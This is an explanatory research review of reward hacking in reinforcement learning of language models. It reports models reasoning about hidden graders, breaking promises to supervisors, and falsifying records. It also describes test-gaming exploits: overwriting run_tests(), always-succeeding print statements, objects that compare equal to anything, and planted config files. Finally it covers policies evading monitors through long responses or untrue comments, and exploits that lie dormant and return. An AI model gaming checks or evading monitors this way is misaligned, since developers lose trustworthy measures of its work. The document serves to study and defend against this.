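Safety training had uneven effects. On the impossible software task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The post leaves open whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

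A model that reasons about a grader doesn't necessarily act on its conclusions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models do so by changing what they believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described what OpenAI's grader rewards and what the company's leadership wants. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in behaviour between the copies reflects whose preference the model follows.

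In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version of o3 from the same reinforcement learning run broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a second test, about falsifying reports, the difference was also much larger in the late version.

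Højmark and colleagues also measured preferences unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training continued, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. The same method found an average shift of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat, compared with 33 points in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 2 points in the original and only 15 in a cheating version.

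The o3 results all come from one training run without safety training, and the documents may have made graders unusually prominent in the models' reasoning. The experiment still shows that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what it believes about its grader, and when the grader is hidden, the model has to guess. A policy might guess that the hidden tests repeat the examples in the prompt, and so write code that special-cases them. If the guess is right, the policy has found an exploit that random sampling might have taken much longer to produce.

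Some exploits don't require such reasoning. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model can learn a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering how anyone will grade it. Hiding the rule does not discourage a habit that already earns reward.

Models may also find a hidden grader by searching for it. Højmark and colleagues describe how o3 found a grading file in its workspace and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. A grader that returns detailed errors after each attempt can reveal much of what the developer meant to hide.

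Closing one channel may leave others open. *The Verification Horizon* reports that agents overfitted to visible tests in 30% of rollouts on software tasks and wrote changes aimed at the evaluator in 8.78%. In an environment that its developers had already hardened, the overfitted rollouts succeeded 51.6% of the time and those aimed at the evaluator 56.4%, both below the average of 60%. But the 4.3% of rollouts that retrieved an existing solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. These figures are correlations, and agents may have used these methods on particular kinds of task.

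Whether hiding the rule makes a model guess more is an open question. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's definition excludes cases in which the scenario fully describes the grading, so their results can't be used to compare hidden with disclosed graders. A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy with the same fixed grader, describe the grader to only one of them, and measure how much each reasons about grading and how far a known exploit spreads in each.

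Drawing new test inputs makes secrecy less important. A developer can tell the policy that the grader will run its program on random lists of different lengths, and the policy's best response is still to write a program that works on any list.

### Opaque incentives for people

Economists have studied similar questions about workers and customers. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee who divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier, though the employer doesn't. An employee who knows the pay rule can concentrate on whichever task pays best for the effort, but a risk-averse employee who doesn't know which task will count for more will work on both. Opaque pay produces more balanced work but exposes the employee to more risk. In some settings it is better for the employer than any transparent scheme in the model.

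The argument depends on the worker thinking ahead and disliking uncertainty. A training method that only subtracts the group's average reward doesn't penalize uncertainty. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can favour steadier rewards on hard tasks, as it did with regular half points in the earlier comparison. A model that reasons about its grader might also hedge as the employee does, but this hasn't been tested.

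Keeping a rule secret can also hurt the party that keeps it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires people based on two features. One feature, such as education, makes people more productive, while the other is merely common among talented applicants. If the firm publishes its rule, less talented applicants copy the second feature, and it stops being informative. Talented applicants then have to acquire more of the first feature to stand out, which can leave the firm with more productive staff. Publishing the rule helps only if the first feature raises productivity enough or is sufficiently easier for talented people to acquire. The closest parallel for graders is that a developer can safely disclose a check that only correct work passes, but disclosing a superficial check invites imitation.

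*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested the effect of hiding a formula in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them up to 1,000 shillings a week if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula. The formula for high earners rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Participants who couldn't see it did the opposite, making about 7 fewer calls and sending about 14 more texts. Those who saw it made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts. These changes were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

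Revealing the formula had a clearer effect on accuracy. Across all the goals, the standard formula's typical error rose from $4.00 when it was secret to $4.93 when participants could see it. Björkegren and colleagues also built a formula that gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change. Its error rose from $3.80 to $4.31, so relying more on features that are hard to fake nearly halved the accuracy lost by revealing the formula.

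The result supports hiding a formula from people who get little feedback on it. Participants received one payment at the end of a week, whereas a policy is graded on each of thousands of rollouts. Hiding a formula should therefore protect it for less time in reinforcement learning.

### When the developer can't read the grader either

A developer can still read a test suite that is hidden from the policy, see that every list in it has at most three numbers, and add a longer one. A learned reward model is harder to correct because nobody can read its rule. A developer can discover that it overrates long answers only by testing it on examples, and will miss any error outside those examples. Replacing a readable suite with a learned grader to make the rule harder for the policy to learn therefore also makes faults in the grader harder for the developer to find.

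Hiding the tests also makes it harder for outside users to find and report tests that reject valid solutions. Zeng and colleagues accept some of the risk of openness by giving agents public checks for many steps, but they grade mostly on hidden cases. They derive the instructions and the tests from the same existing source, such as a published specification, so a correct reading of the instructions should be enough to pass.

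Even then, the public tests can give false confidence. In one attempt to build a layout engine for web pages, the agent passed every public test but made a mistake in sizing floating elements, such as images with text running alongside them. Only 2 public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. The larger set could catch the mistake because it was hidden, but the agent had no signal that its own checks were too narrow.

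When a grader draws new inputs for each run, a surprising verdict may not recur. Saving the inputs or the random seed with each verdict lets the developer repeat the same grading, see which input a program failed on, and decide whether the program or the generator was at fault.

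## Detecting and removing an exploit during training

Patching a test suite, hardening a judge and drawing new inputs all work best when the developer knows what to guard against. Otherwise, the developer has to find the exploit during the run. The training record holds the responses, the verdicts, the reward curve and the policy's probabilities. If the grader is fixed, analyzing the rewards in that record cannot reveal an exploit.

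### Why the rewards look the same either way

Suppose two developers train the same policy on `second_largest` with the same three assertions and random seed. The first needs a function that works on any list. The second will only ever call it on the three lists in the assertions, so the special-cased program is a correct solution for that developer. Both runs produce the same programs, verdicts and weights at every step, even though the first developer's run may contain many exploits and the second's contains none.

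*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this in general. Let R(x, y) be the grader's verdict on response y to task x, and let T(x, y) be 1 if the response is truly correct and 0 otherwise. Assume the grader accepts every correct response, so T never exceeds R. Let L_t be the whole record up to step t. The proof compares a world in which every accepted response is correct (T = R) with one in which some accepted responses are wrong (T = T₁).

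Training starts from the same weights in both worlds. If the records agree up to some step, the policy samples the same response next, the grader returns the same verdict and the update is the same, because T plays no part in any of these. The records therefore agree at the following step too, and so on through the run. Across all the random choices in training,

distribution of L_t when T = R is identical to distribution of L_t when T = T₁

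If the record has the same distribution in runs with exploits and in clean runs, any alarm computed from it will go off equally often in both. An alarm that caught 90% of runs with exploits would also go off in 90% of clean runs.

Knowing that the run contains exploits doesn't show which accepted responses they are. For any rule T₁, the opposite rule R − T₁ swaps the right and wrong accepted responses. The record is the same under both, so a guess about any accepted response is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Every training correction that relies on the record alone also fails, because an update that reduces exploits under one rule reduces correct responses under the other. For example, a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits exploits and correct responses alike. If the average drift (the KL divergence) is D, the share of either can change by at most √(D/2),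 or 10 percentage points when D is 0.02.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible meaning of "correct", but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task if it uses knowledge of that task. Anyone who reads the special-cased program next to its description knows that it is wrong. When Zhao and colleagues' policy began to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens, this was suspicious only because people know that a solution needs some working. A sudden jump in reward, by contrast, could come from an exploit or a newly learned skill.

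### Audits and what to do with them

The most direct source of outside knowledge is an audit of accepted responses with the oracle. Skipping the rejected responses reduces the number of audits needed to find an exploit. Suppose an always-accepted exploit makes up 5% of rollouts and the other rollouts pass 20% of the time. About 21% of accepted rollouts then use the exploit, so 13 random audits of accepted rollouts have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Sampling from all rollouts would take 59 audits for the same chance.

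In the earlier timetable, such an exploit took 29 steps to grow from 2% to 5% of rollouts and another 25 to reach 50%. A developer who audited one accepted rollout per step would have at least a 94% chance of seeing the exploit before it reached 5%. They might not recognise it, though, because one wrong program among several audits may be an honest mistake. In about half of the disagreements that Zhang examined, the code was not wrong.

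Audits can also steer the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* adds a correction to each update. Let g be the direction in the policy's weights that raises the average reward fastest, and let m be the direction that raises the probability of exploits fastest. The audits supply an estimate of m. Simply subtracting m would push exploits down, but it might push correct responses down too, because both depend on the same weights. The method therefore removes the part of m that lies along g and subtracts only the remainder, m⊥:

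update = g − λm⊥

where λ sets the strength. Because m⊥ is at right angles to g, the correction leaves the growth of the average reward unchanged at that moment. Accepted responses are either correct or exploits, so whatever probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses. The exploits' probability changes at the rate

m · g − λ‖m⊥‖²

and it falls if λ is large enough to make this negative.

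For the earlier prompt with 10% correct responses, 30% exploits and 60% rejected responses, m · g is 0.079 and ‖m⊥‖² is 0.0104, so λ has to exceed about 7.6 for exploits to shrink. Without the correction, exploits grow at a rate of 0.079 and correct responses at only 0.014. With λ = 10, exploits shrink at a rate of 0.025 and correct responses grow at 0.118, while their combined share still grows at 0.094.

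The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every exploit the policy writes. Auditing only a sample can work if the resulting direction still points against exploits in general. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each audited exploit's contribution by its chance of being audited, so an exploit with a one-in-four chance counts four times. Rare audits therefore give noisy corrections, and the method does not protect against any kind of response the developer never audits.

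The most encouraging result comes from the paper's digit-replacement experiment, in which ordinary training had left almost no correct responses. With the correction, 97.2% of responses were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Partial auditing had a large effect here, but the audits were error-free and the task has exactly one shortcut, so a sample of exploits is unusually representative. In a simulated task with a simple neural policy, auditing only a small fraction left exploits common. Subtracting m without removing the part along g at first reduced correct responses as well as exploits.

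### Making an exploit unreliable with a monitor

A monitor is a second check that reads rollouts and flags the ones that look like exploits. It turns an always-accepted exploit into one that pays only sometimes. If the monitor catches the exploit with probability c, and a caught exploit scores −k instead of 1, its expected reward is

(1 − c) − ck

With c = 0.5 and k = 1, this is 0, so the exploit is no better on average than an ordinary wrong answer, even though half of its appearances still earn full reward.

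The exploit declines when this figure is below the average reward of the other rollouts. This comparison is exact for methods such as Dr. GRPO that only subtract the group's mean. The table gives the smallest penalty that makes the exploit decline, ignoring false alarms, and the reward lost to that penalty if the monitor also flags 10% of correct programs.

| Exploits caught | Penalty k needed if no honest attempt passes | Penalty k needed if 20% pass | Average reward left for a correct program, using the larger penalty |
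|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 3 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | 0 |

A weak monitor can stop an exploit, but only with penalties that also fall heavily on honest attempts. A monitor that flags correct programs as often as exploits, as in the last row, can't help.

Discarding flagged rollouts avoids these penalties, but a discarded exploit is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Exploits that the monitor misses still earn full reward, so training still reinforces the exploit on average whenever c is below 1. Discarding can therefore slow the exploit's growth but can't reverse it.

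A public benchmark of interventions compared the two approaches on a loophole that let a program overwrite its own tests. Qwen3 4B was trained for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which a program could replace by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the name but didn't say that replacing the function was possible. The untrained model replaced it, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. Models learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training they exploited it on about 79% of test problems.

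With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalizing exploits kept their rate at about 0%, while discarding them left it at 0.9% and slowly rising. The researchers think this was because discarding removed successful exploits but not related behaviour, such as writing a correct solution and replacing the test function anyway. Models trained with either approach were slightly better at programming than models trained without the loophole, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

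The gap between penalizing and discarding flagged rollouts was wider with imperfect monitors. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, classified only about 80% of rollouts correctly during training. Penalties based on the probe still kept all runs free of the exploit, but one run that used it to discard rollouts failed. A Claude Haiku 4.5 judge classified only about half of rollouts correctly but caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. Penalties based on the judge held the exploit back, but two of the three runs that discarded the rollouts it flagged failed. Across all the imperfect monitors, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four discarding runs and one penalty run.

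The judge's record shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a monitor. Most of its errors must have been false alarms, so c was high and honest work suffered more, and the models it supervised learned noticeably less programming. At equal accuracy, penalties reduced programming performance by about 2.3 percentage points more than discarding did.

The one penalty failure that the researchers traced in detail closely follows the formula. They had made a monitor with access to the ground truth wrong 10% of the time. A response earned 0.5 for its format and 3 for passing, and the penalty was 3. A caught exploit therefore scored 0.5, the same as a badly wrong program, which is k = 0 in the formula. The exploit averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 and spread at the expense of wrong answers. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.10.

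Policies may also have learned to get past the monitors. In runs where the exploit took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end of training. In one run with the judge, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge did worst on long responses. In one run with the probe, the programs that escaped detection tended to have more comments, some of them untrue. The last two examples are single runs, which the researchers treat as suggestive, but they are what one would expect of a monitor with systematic errors. If a monitor misses half of all exploits at random, c is 0.5 for every variant, but if c is 1 for short exploits and 0 for long ones, training favours the long ones.

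### Stronger judges and held-out tests

A developer can monitor training by periodically running a more expensive grader, without using its scores in the reward, to see whether its scores and the cheap grader's are drifting apart. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their graders marked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored the same answers on the same criteria.

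Because the answers and rubrics were the same, any difference in score came from the graders. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had started to credit since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This isolates what the policy has recently learned to get rewarded for. Under the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

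The medical policy's score on HealthBench confirmed that some of the weak grader's extra credit did not reflect better answers. Under the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while training against the stronger grader kept improving it. The peak was not visible in the training reward, which was still at or near its highest at the end of every run.

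The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were almost the same. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were only on the right topic. Using a stronger judge from the same broad family may therefore make an exploit succeed less often without eliminating any particular exploit. The judges on a panel can share these blind spots too, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a better reference, not as the truth.

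They also found a warning signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four runs it tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. This is consistent with the proof about training records, because the signal depends on how the policy interprets the rubric's text, which the rewards don't capture.

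A judge of this kind can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges not shown the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete by the rubric's standard but less accurate and less concise.

The easiest second check on a program is a set of tests that the reward never uses. *EvilGenie* measured how much these tests add, using three finished coding agents on 154 problems. In total, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed the withheld ones. Seven were exploits and three were heuristics, such as always printing 0 for large inputs. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, and each failed only one withheld test. Three other heuristic programs passed the withheld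 tests because they happened to suit the problem's poor spread of test cases.

A GPT-5 judge that read the problem and the final program did better. On problems with clear descriptions, it gave one false alarm and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed no exploits, so the withheld tests added little to it. However, the comparison included only 12 true exploits, and none of the agents had trained against that judge. The Haiku judge in the benchmark of interventions also looked better before training than during it. *EvilGenie* still found that no hard-coded solution to a clearly described problem passed every withheld test, so running these tests before a judge is a useful filter that takes little compute.

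### An exploit that goes away and comes back

An exploit can persist after it is found and no longer rewarded, and even a clear fall in its frequency can be temporary. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems whose test function the models could overwrite. In the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but their own incorrect programs failed the new assertions. The rewriting earned little reward, and for about 15 steps the models turned to solving the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using `print` statements that always succeed. This pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

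The clumsy rewrite had a low acceptance rate a in the growth equation, so its disappearance was no evidence about the `print` version, whose a was 1. A developer who counted exploits at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away without intervention. A shortage of reward from honest solutions brought on the `print` version. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding solutions and never relapsed, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did relapse. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts per step could contribute to training, lower limits made the relapse happen earlier.

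Their remedy scores each rollout for signs of the exploit inside the model and reduces its reward before GRPO computes the advantages. To find the signs, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about matters other than programming. One sentence in each pair took a shortcut and the other did the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gives a "shortcut" direction. How far a rollout's activations lie along it separated exploits from other rollouts almost perfectly. For a rollout whose score is z standard deviations above its group's average, the reward r becomes

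r′ = r(1 − α·sigmoid(z))

and rollouts at or below the average keep their full reward.

With α = 2, the chosen setting, the factor in brackets is negative for every rollout with an above-average score. At z = 1, an exploit that earned 3.5 gets about −1.6, so this "discount" is really a penalty, with k at about 0.46. At α = 1, the same exploit would keep about 0.94, more than the 0.5 that a wrong program earned for compiling. That probably explains why the exploit remained in 84.0% of responses at α = 1 and only 24.9% at α = 2.

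| Training of Phi-4-mini | Responses that exploit the tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests writable, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a Claude 4.5 Haiku judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Reward reduced by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Tests not writable | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Wu and Tang measured exploits with the tests still writable and problem-solving with the tests protected, so the last column can't include exploits. The method also worked on Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen3 models, where it cut exploits to between 15.1% and 18.1%. It left far more exploits than protecting the test file did, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. They applied the method from the first step, so the experiment shows how to suppress an exploit but not how to remove one that already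 dominates.

### Gone or dormant

The best evidence on removal comes from an experiment that switched the grader mid-run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems using a test harness with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit early with a success status, or plant a configuration file that changes how the tests run. By step 180, about 40% of rollouts used exploits. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy under a different grader.

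In the copies with two of the three loopholes closed, the policy shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all exploits 60 steps later. By then, 49% to 61% of rollouts exploited it. The partial repair therefore didn't reduce the total amount of exploitation.

The researchers trained another copy with a complete test suite. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and correct solutions recovered to about 49%. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed grader. The exploit rate was above 25% again after 22 more steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

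They attribute the quick relapse to an ability that the correct rewards had left intact. To measure it, they showed each copy a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. An ordinary honest model got all three points right on about 15% of the exploits, compared with 74% for the copy at the switch. The share was still about 73% while correct rewards were keeping the exploit rate at 3%. Only random rewards, which would teach the policy nothing useful, brought it back down to 15%.

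A simpler explanation for at least part of the relapse may be that 3% of rollouts still used an exploit after the repair, probably far more than before training. By the growth equation's exact solution for tasks that no honest attempt solves, an exploit takes about seven times as long to reach 25% of rollouts from 0.1% as from 3%. The measured ratio was 7.5. If the untrained model exploited the tests about once in 1,000 attempts, the leftover 3% would account for nearly all the difference without any hidden ability.

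The questions also test whether a model can explain an exploit, not whether it is inclined to use it. Zhang adds that rising scores on such tests don't show whether training created a tendency or selected one the model already had. Still, the ability seems to matter somewhat. When Beigi and colleagues removed the matching directions from the exploiting model's activations, its exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while its programming accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%.

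A control experiment could separate the two explanations. A researcher would fine-tune a fresh copy of the untrained model on just enough examples of the exploit that it appeared in 3% of rollouts, then train both this copy and the repaired model with the flawed grader. If the repaired model relapsed sooner, its earlier training would have had a lasting effect that the 3% rate didn't reveal.

A developer can use the same test to judge whether an exploit is gone. The developer can first put the policy back in the flawed environment, as Wu and Tang did when they left the tests writable for their final measurement, and count with an oracle how often the exploit appears. Counts under the repaired grader are not enough, because the policy has no reason to use the exploit there. The developer can then train a disposable copy on the old grader and measure how long the exploit takes to return. If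 it returns as slowly as it first appeared in the untrained model, it is gone for practical purposes. If it is absent from the samples but returns several times faster, it is dormant. The copy also has to be tested on loopholes other than the one the developer repaired, because closing two of three loopholes only moved the exploits elsewhere.

A developer who reloads an earlier checkpoint still needs this test, because the last checkpoint that looked clean may soon start exploiting the tests again. In the original run, the share of exploits that the model could fully explain passed 35% at about step 124, but the exploit rate didn't reach 25% until about step 164. Among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5%, those with high scores on the questions exploited the tests in 37% of rollouts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. About a third of the understanding of exploits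 that the questions revealed never appeared in the model's written reasoning.
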